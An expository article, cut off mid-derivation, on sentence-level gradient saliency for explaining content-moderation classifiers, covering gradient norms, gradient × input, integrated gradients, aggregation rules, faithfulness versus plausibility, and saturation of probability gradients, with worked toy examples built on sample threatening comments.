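# Sentence-level gradient saliency as an explanation of text classifier decisions

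## What does it mean to explain a flag by highlighting sentences?

Sentence-level gradient saliency is a technique for explaining a text classifier's output by marking the sentences to which the classifier's score responds most strongly. The classifiers discussed here screen text for material that a policy forbids, such as hate speech, threats or sexual content. Platforms run them on users' posts, and companies that offer language models run them on users' prompts and the models' answers. When a text's score passes a set limit, the classifier flags the text, and the highlighted sentences should give a reader some idea of why.

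*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) models moderation as a function that returns 1 if a text is harmful under a given policy and 0 otherwise. In practice, people also review content. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes moderation as a mixture of manual review, review with automated help, and full automation. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports that social media platforms immediately remove what the system flags with high confidence, while trained reviewers handle the remaining violations, users' reports and appeals.

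### From a comment to a flag

Take a comment of three sentences: "Our landlord came round again. He is a parasite. Someone should burn his house down."

The classifier first splits the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Landlord" may stay whole or become "land" and "lord". A table inside the model then converts each token into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers learned during training. *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, 2014) points out that some conversion of this kind is necessary because text consists of symbols and neural networks operate on continuous quantities. Saliency also depends on this conversion, because anyone with access to the model can shift the embedding of a word such as "parasite" by a tiny amount, which is impossible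 with the word itself.

The embeddings pass through the network, now usually a transformer, whose layers mix information between tokens. By the last layer, the numbers at "burn" also depend on "house" and "someone". The network then outputs a logit, the raw score for a label, which can be any number, positive or negative. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI moderation classifier with eight separate output heads, one for each category it covers, including hate, violence and self-harm.

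A sigmoid function turns a single logit $z$ into a probability:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A sigmoid turns a logit of 0 into 0.5 and a logit of 2 into about 0.88. With one sigmoid per category, a comment can count as both hateful and violent. When the labels exclude each other, as "safe" and "unsafe" do, designers use a softmax instead, which exponentiates every logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

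The last step is to apply a threshold. An operator might flag every comment whose probability of violence exceeds 0.5, and can change the threshold at any time without modifying the network.

### The gradient and where saliency maps came from

Suppose someone nudges one number in the embedding of "parasite" by a very small amount and runs the classifier again. The change in the score, divided by the size of the nudge, is a slope. The gradient at a token is the list of these slopes, one for each number in the embedding. If $g$ is the gradient at an embedding $e$, and $\delta$ is a small change to that embedding, then the score $S$ behaves approximately like this:

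$$S(e+\delta) \approx S(e) + g \cdot \delta$$

The approximation holds only close to the text as written. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, gives all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, so nobody has to do the nudging by hand. The length of $g$, called the gradient norm, measures how sensitive the score is to that token. An aggregation rule, such as a mean or a maximum, combines the norms of a sentence's tokens into one score.

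The idea came to text from image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. The researchers therefore took the absolute gradient at each pixel and drew it as a "saliency map". They interpreted the bright pixels as the ones that need to change least to affect the score most, and expected them to lie on the object. The maps could roughly locate objects, although nobody had trained the network on object positions. In a 2013 competition, the method had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner.

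In 2014, Denil and colleagues built a network that combined word embeddings into sentence embeddings, and sentence embeddings into a document embedding. Stopping the backward pass at the sentence embeddings gave a score for each sentence. Later that year, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) tested these scores on film reviews in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*. They kept only the highest-ranked sentences and used a second, much simpler classifier to predict whether each review was positive or negative. It was right for 83.04% of reviews when given the full text, 82.84% when given at most a fifth of the sentences, chosen by score, and 73.20% when given the same share chosen at random. So the highest-ranked sentences carried the reviewer's opinion. This doesn't show that the original network relied on them, because a different classifier made the predictions. The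 method also used the network's sentence layer, which an ordinary transformer classifier lacks.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the gradient to word embeddings in more ordinary networks, and most later work on text has stayed with words or tokens. Some current software also offers sentences as a unit, including the gradient tool for language models documented in Interpreto's *Saliency*. The term "sentence highlighting" can mislead, because Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) use it in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* for a map that scores each word.

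### Sensitivity, contribution and necessity

A reader may think a highlighted sentence shows which sentence the score is most sensitive to, how much each sentence contributed to the score, and which sentence was necessary for the flag. Even for a very simple classifier, each of these questions can have a different answer.

Imagine a classifier that boils each sentence of the landlord comment down to one number and computes a logit for harassment as

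$$z = 4x_{\text{landlord}} + 1x_{\text{parasite}} + 2x_{\text{burn}} - 3$$

Suppose the three numbers are 0.25, 3.5 and 2. The logit is then 5.5 and the probability is above 0.99. Deleting a sentence means setting its number to zero.

| Sentence | Slope | Contribution to the logit | Logit without it | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our landlord came round again. | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
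| He is a parasite. | 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Someone should burn his house down. | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

The harmless remark about the landlord ranks highest by sensitivity. A small change to its number moves the logit four times as far as the same change to the number for the "parasite" sentence. Yet the remark supplied only 1 of the 8.5 points that the sentences added, while the call to arson supplied the most. The remark's slope would still be 4 if its number were zero and it had supplied nothing.

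At a threshold of 0.5, no single sentence was necessary for the flag. The insult alone would bring the probability to 0.62 and the call to arson alone to 0.73, so the text would still be flagged if either one were deleted. At a threshold of 0.9, both sentences are necessary, because deleting either one removes the flag. The slopes and contributions are the same in both cases because their calculation doesn't use the threshold.

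A linear score is also an easy case, because a sentence's contribution equals the drop in the logit when the sentence is removed. In a real network, sentences interact, and the size of a contribution depends on the method used to compute it and on the neutral input the method starts from.

Researchers distinguished sensitivity from contribution early. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) warns that the squared gradient norm is "not directly related to the amount of evidence" for a category. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write that sensitivity explains a variation of the score rather than the score itself. In their example, a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers, a sensitivity map can highlight the flowers because changing those pixels to reveal more of the bird would raise the rooster score, even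 though flowers aren't evidence of a rooster. More recently, *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) makes the same distinction between gradients, which measure local sensitivity, and other methods, which divide a prediction into additive contributions.

The gradient norm also has no sign, so it cannot separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. Samek and colleagues show this with a message that a network correctly classified as medicine. A method that splits the score into contributions marked words such as "astronaut" as evidence against that label, but the sensitivity map could not make this distinction. In content moderation, a sentence like "I would never hurt anyone" could receive a strong highlight because it lowers the score.

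Li and colleagues found something similar in a trained sentiment classifier, a simple recurrent network that reads text word by word. For the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", saliency fell almost entirely on the words about the plot. Yet the network labelled the whole sentence very negative and, when given only the clause about the plot, confidently labelled it positive. The most salient words were therefore evidence against the label the network chose. This is one sentence and an old kind of network, and one of the two other networks they tried emphasised "I hate the movie" instead. Still, the example shows that sensitivity and contribution can differ in a trained classifier as well as in invented arithmetic.

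A word can be necessary for a flag without being sufficient for it. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) give the example "I hate women". In a perfect classifier, the word "women" should be fairly necessary for the flag, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but far from sufficient, because mentioning women is harmless. They estimate necessity by replacing the word, often together with others, with text from a language model and recording how the prediction changes. To estimate sufficiency, they keep the word and replace others around it. Their scores are for words, but the distinction also applies to sentences. In the landlord comment, with the threshold at 0.5, two sentences were each sufficient and none was necessary.

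### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the classifier relies on, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that doing so is dangerous.

Suppose a woman writes a long post about asylum rules, and one sentence mentions the slur that a stranger shouted at her. The classifier flags the post as hateful, and the explanation highlights that sentence. A moderator will probably find this convincing. But suppose that replacing the slur with "a name" barely changes the score, while removing the references to immigrants lowers it almost to zero. Then the classifier flagged the post for its topic, and the highlight is plausible but unfaithful. A gradient map can produce such a highlight because the slope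 at the slur may be steep even when the words about immigration contribute most of the score.

Classifiers do pick up topics in this way. Markov and colleagues report that their models could label the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hate. They suspected the cause was the training data, where 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase were undesired content. An earlier version had also classified "black women." as hateful with high confidence. An explanation that always highlights the sentence with a slur, when there is one, would hide this kind of fault from the people best placed to notice it.

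Jacovi and Goldberg say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when faithfulness has legal consequences. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, regardless of whether the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful.

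Asking people whether a highlight looks right, or checking whether it helps them, therefore can't measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly, so researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the highlighted text and scoring what remains. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg would accept degrees of faithfulness and ask whether a method is faithful enough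 for a given use.

### Who reads the highlights

Moderators need to find the offending passage quickly and then judge it against the policy themselves. Calabrese and colleagues timed 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, each of whom judged 2,400 posts. Highlighting spans such as the target of an insult and the dehumanising comparison in colour saved 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4%, with no significant change in accuracy. Showing the general policy rule saved no time. The spans came from human annotators, partly because the best available model for producing them had an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of only about 53%. The study is therefore evidence that good highlights help, but little evidence about gradients. A moderator can do well with an unfaithful highlight, provided it points to the real violation.

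Someone appealing against a removal, by contrast, needs to know which sentence was necessary for the flag in order to contest the decision or rewrite the post. A highlight that is only plausible could lead them to defend or delete the wrong sentence. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites a survey of 907 Reddit users with removed posts, in which 37% did not understand why their post was removed. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" (quoted from Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). *Article 17*, an unofficial commentary on that provision, adds that the statement must identify the facts relied on and disclose any automated decision-making.

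Developers hunting false positives depend most on faithfulness, because they are looking for cases where the classifier works in a way nobody intended. *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for the Learning Interpretability Tool, a program for inspecting models, recommends using highlights to form hypotheses and then testing them on edited texts. In its example, a sentiment classifier had labelled a film review negative, and two gradient-based methods gave noticeable weight to "actress" and "her", which raised the suspicion of sexism. Changing the words to "actor" and "his" left the prediction unchanged and its confidence about the same.

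## How does a gradient become a score for a sentence?

An ordinary transformer classifier has no layer for sentences, so highlighting a sentence takes two calculations. The first turns each token's gradient into a number, and the second combines the numbers within a sentence. Developers use several formulas for each calculation, and the choice can change which sentence is highlighted.

For the landlord comment, with a classifier that has an output for violence, the procedure runs like this:

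1. Split the comment into sentences with a program such as spaCy or NLTK, and note which tokens belong to each sentence.
2. Choose the target, the single number whose gradient the method will compute. Here it is the violence logit.
3. Run the classifier on the whole comment, then run one backward pass from the target. This gives a gradient at every token's embedding.
4. Reduce each gradient to one token score.
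5. Combine the token scores within each sentence using an aggregation rule, and highlight the sentence or sentences with the highest result.

Sentence splitting can fail on users' posts because people leave out full stops. If a comment is one unpunctuated line, the splitter may return a single sentence, which leaves nothing to rank. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, split at line breaks before running NLTK, which at least separates unpunctuated lines.

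Long texts cause a different problem. In *BERT-β*, Tan, Hu and colleagues (2021) used BERT, a common transformer that in their set-up could take 510 tokens plus a start marker and an end marker. They cut longer articles to the first 128 tokens and the last 382. A sentence in the missing middle has no gradient because the classifier never received it. If a tool leaves that sentence unhighlighted, a moderator will probably assume that the classifier processed it and classified it as harmless.

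The network mixes information between tokens, so deleting the remark about the landlord's visit could also change the scores of the other two sentences, even though their words stay the same.

### Three formulas for a token

Write $S$ for the target, $e_i$ for the embedding of token $i$, and $g_i$ for the gradient of $S$ at that embedding. Written out, the gradient norm is

$$\|g_i\| = \sqrt{\sum_k g_{ik}^2}$$

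The sum runs over the components $k$ of the embedding. The norm is the rate at which the score changes when the embedding moves slightly in the direction that affects the score most, which need not lead towards any real word.

Gradient × input multiplies each number in the embedding by its slope and adds up the products:

$$e_i \cdot g_i = \sum_k e_{ik}\, g_{ik}$$

Gradient × input estimates how far the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero and the slope stayed constant. A positive result counts as evidence for the label and a negative one as evidence against it. This result can differ sharply from the gradient norm for the same token. For example, an embedding of (2, 1) with a gradient of (1, −2) has a gradient norm of about 2.24, but its gradient × input is 2 − 2 = 0 because the score is sensitive to changes in the embedding, but not in the direction of zero.

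You can't always tell from a tool's name which formula it uses. Tan and colleagues use "saliency map" for the gradient norm, while the *Saliency* tool in Interpreto multiplies gradients by embeddings unless the user turns this off.

Integrated gradients replaces the single slope with an average of many. The method starts from a baseline text with embeddings $e'_i$, such as a row of padding tokens, and moves every embedding in a straight line towards its real value. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

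$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial e_i}\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The classifier's input is the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the real comment at $\alpha = 1$. At values in between, the input is made of embeddings partway between padding and a word, which no actual text produces.

In exchange, the method has a property called completeness: the token scores add up exactly to the change in the target. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, set out the short proof. Let $h(\alpha)$ be the classifier's score at a point on the path. By the chain rule, the slope of $h$ at that point is the sum, over all tokens, of the distance $e_i - e'_i$ multiplied by the gradient there. Integrating the slope of $h$ from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the score, and integrating each token's term gives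 its $\mathrm{IG}_i$. Therefore

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = S(e) - S(e')$$

With an all-zero baseline, gradient × input satisfies this equation only when the classifier is linear. Sarpong and Commey describe the method as integrated gradients with a single step and the same baseline.

Gradient × input and integrated gradients can give different results when a classifier multiplies two numbers. Suppose a comment consists of "I know where he sleeps" and "I have the petrol", and a classifier treats neither as a threat without the other. It gives each sentence the number 1 and multiplies the two numbers, so the score is 1. If either number were 0, the score would be 0. The slope for each sentence equals the other sentence's number, so gradient × input gives both sentences 1. These total 2, although the score is only 1 higher than it would be with both numbers at 0. Integrated gradients instead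 averages each slope along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Each slope rises steadily from 0 to 1 along that path, so each sentence gets ½, and the two add up to the score's increase of 1.

The scores still depend on the baseline. If the baseline already contains "I know where he sleeps", so that the path runs from (1, 0) to (1, 1), integrated gradients gives that sentence 0 and the petrol sentence 1. The scores from an empty baseline are also correct, but they compare the whole comment with an empty text, while these measure what the petrol sentence added.

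Developers disagree about which baseline should represent an empty text. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) suggest the unknown-word token. Walker and Ewetz start from the embedding of the end-of-text token. The Python library ferret puts padding tokens between the start and end markers. Because the markers are the same in the baseline and the text, they score zero, and the whole change in the target is attributed to tokens that belong to the text. If the baseline replaced the markers too, part of the total would go to them, and they belong to no sentence.

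A computer can only approximate the integral, by computing the gradient at a number of points. Sarpong and Commey give 20 to 300 points as the typical range. Walker and Ewetz used 20, and Zafar and colleagues used 300. Each point takes one backward pass, while the simpler formulas need only one in total. By completeness, the scores should add up to the change in the logit, so comparing the two shows whether enough points were used.

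### How the aggregation rule picks the sentence

Suppose the tokens in three sentences have these gradient × input scores. Sentence A has four tokens, which score 0.9, −0.8, 0.7 and −0.6. Sentence B has twenty tokens that each score 0.05. Sentence C has five tokens. One scores 0.4 and the others score 0.

| Aggregation rule | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | B |
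| Mean | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | C |
| Absolute sum | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | A |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.4 | A |

Every row uses the same classifier, text and token scores. Someone who wanted to highlight a particular sentence could find a defensible rule that does so.

B wins under the signed sum because it has twenty words, although none of them matters much. If B stopped after seven words, its sum would be 0.35 and C would overtake it. The same would happen if the writer had split B into three sentences of seven, seven and six words, so adding two full stops can move the highlight even if the token scores don't change. This length bias is worse for the absolute sum and the sum of gradient norms, because extra tokens can never lower the total.

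Dividing by the number of tokens removes this advantage but introduces dilution. C ranks first under the mean because it has only four neutral words besides its important one. Adding fifteen more neutral words lowers its mean from 0.08 to 0.02 and puts it last, although the important word still scores 0.4. In content moderation, the mean could therefore miss a slur in a long, otherwise neutral sentence. The maximum avoids dilution because it uses only the highest-scoring token. For the same reason, it ranks B last and would miss a sentence whose hostility comes from many mildly hostile words.

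A's signed sum is low because its positive scores, which total 1.6, nearly cancel its negative scores, which total −1.4, leaving 0.2. "Nobody should kill him" might behave like this, with "kill" raising the violence score and "nobody" lowering it. A small total is appropriate for measuring how much the sentence as a whole contributed, and the absolute sum of 3.0 is much too high. But a developer may also want to know that the classifier reacts strongly to "kill" even here, which the signed sum doesn't show. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately would serve both purposes.

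Another rule adds the gradient vectors of a sentence's tokens first and measures the length of the result:

$$\Big\|\sum_{i} g_i\Big\|$$

The norm of the sum cannot appear in the table because it needs the full vectors. Take two tokens with gradients of (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Each has a norm of 3, so the sum of the norms is 6, but the vectors cancel and the norm of their sum is 0. The sum of norms estimates the largest change in the score when each token can move by one small unit in its own direction, while the norm of the sum estimates the largest change when all the tokens must move by the same small vector. Few questions about a flag, if any, seem to call for moving "someone" and "burn" in the same direction, and the norm of the sum can be zero even when the score is very sensitive to both tokens.

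Interpreto offers the mean, maximum, minimum, sum and a signed maximum, and uses the mean by default. A user who asks for sentence scores and keeps the other defaults therefore gets the average gradient × input of the logit, which risks dilution.

### Which token scores can anyone add up?

Zafar and colleagues score a sentence by summing the scores of its tokens. They argue that the only gradient-based methods suitable for sentence explanations are those whose scores add up to the classifier's output. Integrated gradients qualifies if the baseline's own score is counted as a separate term. Layer-wise relevance propagation also qualifies, because it passes the output score back through the network and keeps the total the same at each layer. They consider the gradient norm and gradient × input to have no sentence version yet, and leave finding one to future work.

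This argument is mathematical. Their experiments compared how stable and useful sentence and word highlights are, using only integrated gradients and SHAP. SHAP estimates contributions by dropping many different combinations of tokens or sentences. Both methods are additive, so the results can't show that non-additive scores do worse.

Walker and Ewetz average token scores over sentences and say their procedure works with any method of scoring tokens. They study how language models produce long answers, so they score the influence of every earlier token on every generated one. For each pair of sentences, they then average the scores of all the token pairs between them. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar method for images, XRAI, which adds up the integrated gradients of the pixels in a region and divides by the region's area.

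An average of this kind measures how much evidence a sentence contains per token. In the invented linear classifier for the landlord comment, the three sentences contributed 1, 3.5 and 4 points to the logit. If each word is one token, the sentences have five, four and six tokens, so their averages are 0.2, 0.88 and 0.67. Averaging therefore moves the insult ahead of the call to arson. The averages also don't add up to anything meaningful, although multiplying each by its token count recovers the original contributions.

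Integrated gradients are additive, so a sentence score of 3 means 3 points of the logit, and a moderator can compare it with the scores of other sentences and with the distance to the threshold. A sum of gradient norms is not measured in logit points, so it would be false to say "this sentence accounts for 60% of the score" on the basis of one. There is also no total to check the calculation against. A sum of gradient × input values is in logit points, but it may be far from the real change, as the petrol example showed.

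Even so, the strict rule seems to go too far if it forbids sentence scores for sensitivity. A sum of norms has the meaning given above whether or not it adds up to the logit, but it would be a mistake to present it as a contribution.

Additivity also doesn't guarantee that a sentence's score equals the effect of removing it. In the petrol example, integrated gradients assigned ½ to each sentence, which adds up to the right total, but deleting either sentence would lower the classifier's score by 1. Zafar and colleagues note that summing token scores relies on the common assumption that features act independently, and sentences that form a threat only in combination break that assumption. For SHAP, they could avoid summing by dropping whole sentences and measuring the result directly. This also takes less computation, because a text of 100 tokens in five sentences has $2^{100}$ combinations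 of tokens but only 32 combinations of sentences.

Negative scores also cause a problem for Walker and Ewetz, who follow influence through a chain of generated sentences. Negative values multiplied along the chain can flip signs and cancel each other out, so their method sets them to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. They tested this on 100 questions with the language model Qwen 3 8B, removing the highest-ranked sentences first and measuring how quickly the model's original answer became improbable (lower results are better). When they scored sentences by removing them one at a time, the full method got 0.186, compared with 0.212 without the rescaling and 0.214 when they also kept the negative values. With scores that combined attention and integrated gradients, the results were 0.351, 0.346 and 0.354, in the same order.

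Most of the benefit in the first comparison came from rescaling, and discarding the negative values made little difference in either comparison. A moderation classifier also has no chain of generated sentences, so these results are a weak reason to discard the signs of its scores. The experiments don't test the averaging either, because Walker and Ewetz used the same sentence averages for their method and for the methods they compared it with.

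### An early comparison in moderation

Tan and colleagues at Yahoo tried several of these token scores in 2021. Their model, BERT-β, predicts how toxic the comments on a news article will be before the article is published, so that editors can reword it or moderators can prepare. They trained the model on 536,711 articles, using the average score that Google's Perspective toxicity classifier gave to each article's comments. The model outputs a probability distribution over toxicity, and for most of the comparisons they took the gradient of the distribution's mean.

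Human judges then marked the most important words in 1,000 articles, choosing how many to mark. Each method selected the same number of tokens, and the researchers measured the share of the marked words that it selected. The average share was 54.9% for the gradient norm and 43.0% for gradient × input, which they call the dot product. It was 46.7% for deleting one token at a time and measuring the change in the prediction, and 38.2% for the coefficients of a separate linear model. Taking the gradient of the distribution's peak instead of its mean raised the norm's share only slightly, to 55.3%.

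Tan and colleagues also tested a hybrid that takes its sign from the dot product and its size from the gradient norm, and it found 54.3%. The hybrid and the dot product give every word the same sign, so the 11-point gap between them must come from the sizes, not from gradient × input pushing words with negative scores to the bottom of the list. One possible reason is that the dot product also depends on the length of a word's embedding and its angle to the gradient, which may have little to do with what people notice in an article. The study doesn't test this explanation.

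The result is evidence about plausibility, since the judges marked the words that looked important to them. Single-token deletion measures a change in the model's output, yet it matched the judges' choices less often than the gradient norm did. The experiment tested only word scores, and the norm's advantage might not carry over to sentence scores, because summing norms favours long sentences and averaging them dilutes the contribution of short phrases. For someone building a sentence highlighter, the study is a reason to compare the norm with signed scores, but it doesn't show which to use.

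### What to report with a highlight

Because there are so many ways to compute a score, a highlighted sentence means little unless whoever produced it explains how. In a July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They organise the methods around five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline the method compares against, which path it follows, how it perturbs the input, and what quantity it conserves while passing a score back through the network. They then propose a ten-item checklist for any study that uses such scores. The right-hand column below applies the checklist to an imaginary report on the landlord comment.

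| Item | What to report | Example for the landlord comment |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and target | Version of the classifier; violence logit |
| R2 | Features, grouping and display | Tokens grouped into three sentences; signed sum; top sentence in colour |
| R3 | Baseline | Padding tokens between the start and end markers |
| R4 | Meaning of absence | A token's embedding equals that of padding |
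| R5 | Path or sampling method | Straight line, 100 steps |
| R6 | Mathematical properties | Token scores add up to the change in the logit |
| R7 | Approximation and randomness | Total within 1% of the actual change; no random sampling |
| R8 | Sanity check | Randomising the classifier's weights changes the scores |
| R9 | Faithfulness and stability | Fall in the logit after deleting the top sentence; change in the scores after small edits |
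| R10 | Known weaknesses | Scores depend on the baseline; points along the path are not real texts |

Sarpong and Commey propose the list and don't claim that the field has adopted it. They wrote it for every kind of data, from credit records to photographs, so the aggregation rule has no item of its own. It belongs under R2, where authors state how they grouped the features and whether they used signed or absolute values. For sentence highlights, the aggregation rule deserves more care than its place in the list suggests, because it alone determined which of A, B and C ranked first.

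The same items help when two tools highlight different sentences. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both tools explain the same target and use the same units of text, then comparing their baselines and how they treat absent features, and then measuring the numerical error in each. They would say the methods really disagree only if all of these match. A tool that averages gradient × input and another that sums gradient norms could pass the first step, since both may explain the violence logit and score the same three sentences. They would differ at the second, because gradient × input measures from an all-zero baseline and the gradient norm uses no baseline. Their highlights would then differ because the first tool measures each sentence's contribution to the logit and the second measures the logit's sensitivity to each sentence.

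## What happens to the scores when the classifier is already certain?

The classifier in the landlord example gives the comment a probability of harassment above 0.99. The gradients can be close to zero even though the classifier is nearly certain. A gradient measures how much the score would change if the input changed slightly, and a score near its upper limit barely changes. Researchers call this saturation.

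Output saturation comes from the last step of the calculation, which squeezes the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. It usually doesn't change the ranking of the sentences, and using a different target fixes it. Internal saturation happens earlier in the network and flattens the logit itself, for example when a comment contains more evidence than the classifier needs. This can move the highlight to an irrelevant sentence, and changing the target doesn't help.

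### How a probability shrinks the gradient

In a classifier with one logit $z$, the probability is $p = \sigma(z)$. Its slope with respect to the logit is

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1+e^{-z})^2} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\cdot\frac{e^{-z}}{1+e^{-z}} = p(1-p)$$

because the first fraction in the product is $p$ and the second is $1-p$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the logit at token $i$, the chain rule gives the gradient of the probability:

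$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial e_i} = p(1-p)\,g_i$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is never larger than 0.25, its value at $p = 0.5$, and it falls towards 0 at both ends. Some tools use the logarithm of the probability instead. The slope of $\log p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/p$, which cancels the $p$ and leaves

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial e_i} = (1-p)\,g_i$$

The table shows what happens to a token whose logit gradient is 2.0.

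| Probability | Gradient of the logit | Gradient of the log-probability | Gradient of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.999 | 2.0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

When the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.999, its gradient becomes 240 times smaller, although the token affects the logit exactly as much as before. The gradient of the log-probability shrinks less when the classifier considers the label unlikely, but it shrinks just as badly when the probability is close to 1. Developers can use the log-probability by accident, because cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the log-probability of the correct label. Anyone who reuses that loss to explain a prediction also gets the factor $1-p$.

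The small scores are accurate in one sense, since a slight edit to a comment scored at 0.999 would leave the probability almost unchanged. But a moderator usually wants to know which sentence supplied the evidence, and scores near zero throughout the comment are unhelpful for the most obvious violations.

### Same ranking, different size

The factor $p(1-p)$ depends on the probability of the whole text, so it is the same for every token. In the landlord example, it is about 0.004. The three sentences contributed 1, 3.5 and 4 points to the logit, and gradient × input of the probability gives them about 0.004, 0.014 and 0.016, so their order and proportions are unchanged. This also holds for the gradient norm, and for a sum, mean or maximum over a sentence's tokens, because each of these scales in proportion to the token scores.

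Comparisons between texts go wrong when the classifier is more certain about some texts than others. Suppose a moderation tool highlights every sentence whose gradient norm exceeds 0.1. In a borderline comment with a probability of 0.60, a sentence that scores 0.48 would be highlighted. In a comment with a probability of 0.999, a sentence with the same effect on the logit would score 0.002 and stay unmarked. The same problem affects a developer who averages scores over thousands of comments to find out which words the classifier responds to. One borderline comment would count as much as 240 near-certain ones, so the average would mostly describe the borderline cases.

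Readers rarely notice this shrinkage because tools tend to rescale the colours. If a tool divides every score by the highest score in the text, the top sentence always gets full colour. For the landlord comment, the rescaled scores are 0.25, 0.88 and 1 whether the target is the logit or the probability. Rescaling makes the highlights visible again, but it also hides how small the original scores were. The top sentence gets a bright highlight even when no sentence has much effect or the scores are only rounding errors.

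Rounding becomes a problem when the probability is very close to 1. Many models run in bfloat16, a compact number format that has no value between about 0.996 and 1, so it rounds 0.999 up to 1. If the software stores the probability in this format and then calculates $p(1-p)$, the result is exactly 0, so every sentence scores 0 and rescaling cannot recover the ranking. With 32-bit numbers, this doesn't happen until the logit reaches about 17.

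Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, gives an example from image recognition. A network classified a photograph as an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. Cai drew heat maps with Grad-CAM, which weights the network's internal feature maps by their gradients. The heat map based on the logit highlighted the animal, but the one based on the probability did not.

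### Taking the gradient of the logit

The obvious remedy is to leave out the sigmoid and take the gradient of the logit. *GAUGE* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this gradient in a system that classifies examples with missing parts, such as a patient's heart scan without the accompanying medical data. The system fills in the missing data, then uses gradients to set how much attention the classifier gives each piece of the input. Each piece's score estimates how much the predicted label's logit would change if a row of zeros replaced that piece.

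They justify using the logit by deriving the gradients. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the logits equals the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the predicted label and 0 for every other label. When the classifier is nearly certain, these two vectors are almost equal, so their difference is close to zero, which shrinks every gradient further back in the network. With the logit as the target, the corresponding vector is constant, however certain the prediction is.

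Their comparison of scoring formulas doesn't test this argument, because it keeps the logit as the target throughout. Averaged over six benchmarks, the system scored 85.62 with its own formula, 84.72 with the gradient norm and 84.34 with random numbers. The small gap between the formula and random numbers also suggests that the system's accuracy is an insensitive measure of explanation quality. For a classifier with one logit, however, using the logit hardly needs an experiment to justify it, because it gives the same ranking as the probability without the shrinkage or rounding.

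### When each token has its own probability

Shrinkage does change a ranking when the scores come from predictions with different probabilities. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* while looking for the training documents that had taught a language model a particular fact. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on documents about invented functions, each of which always returned the same invented value. Only those documents could have taught the model what a given function returns for 67, for example, so the researchers knew which documents a good method should find.

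The simplest method they tested, Grad-Dot, computes two gradients with respect to the model's parameters, one for the answer and one for a training document, and multiplies them together as a dot product. Researchers normally take the document's gradient from the cross-entropy loss, averaged over its tokens. Yu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in length:

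$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

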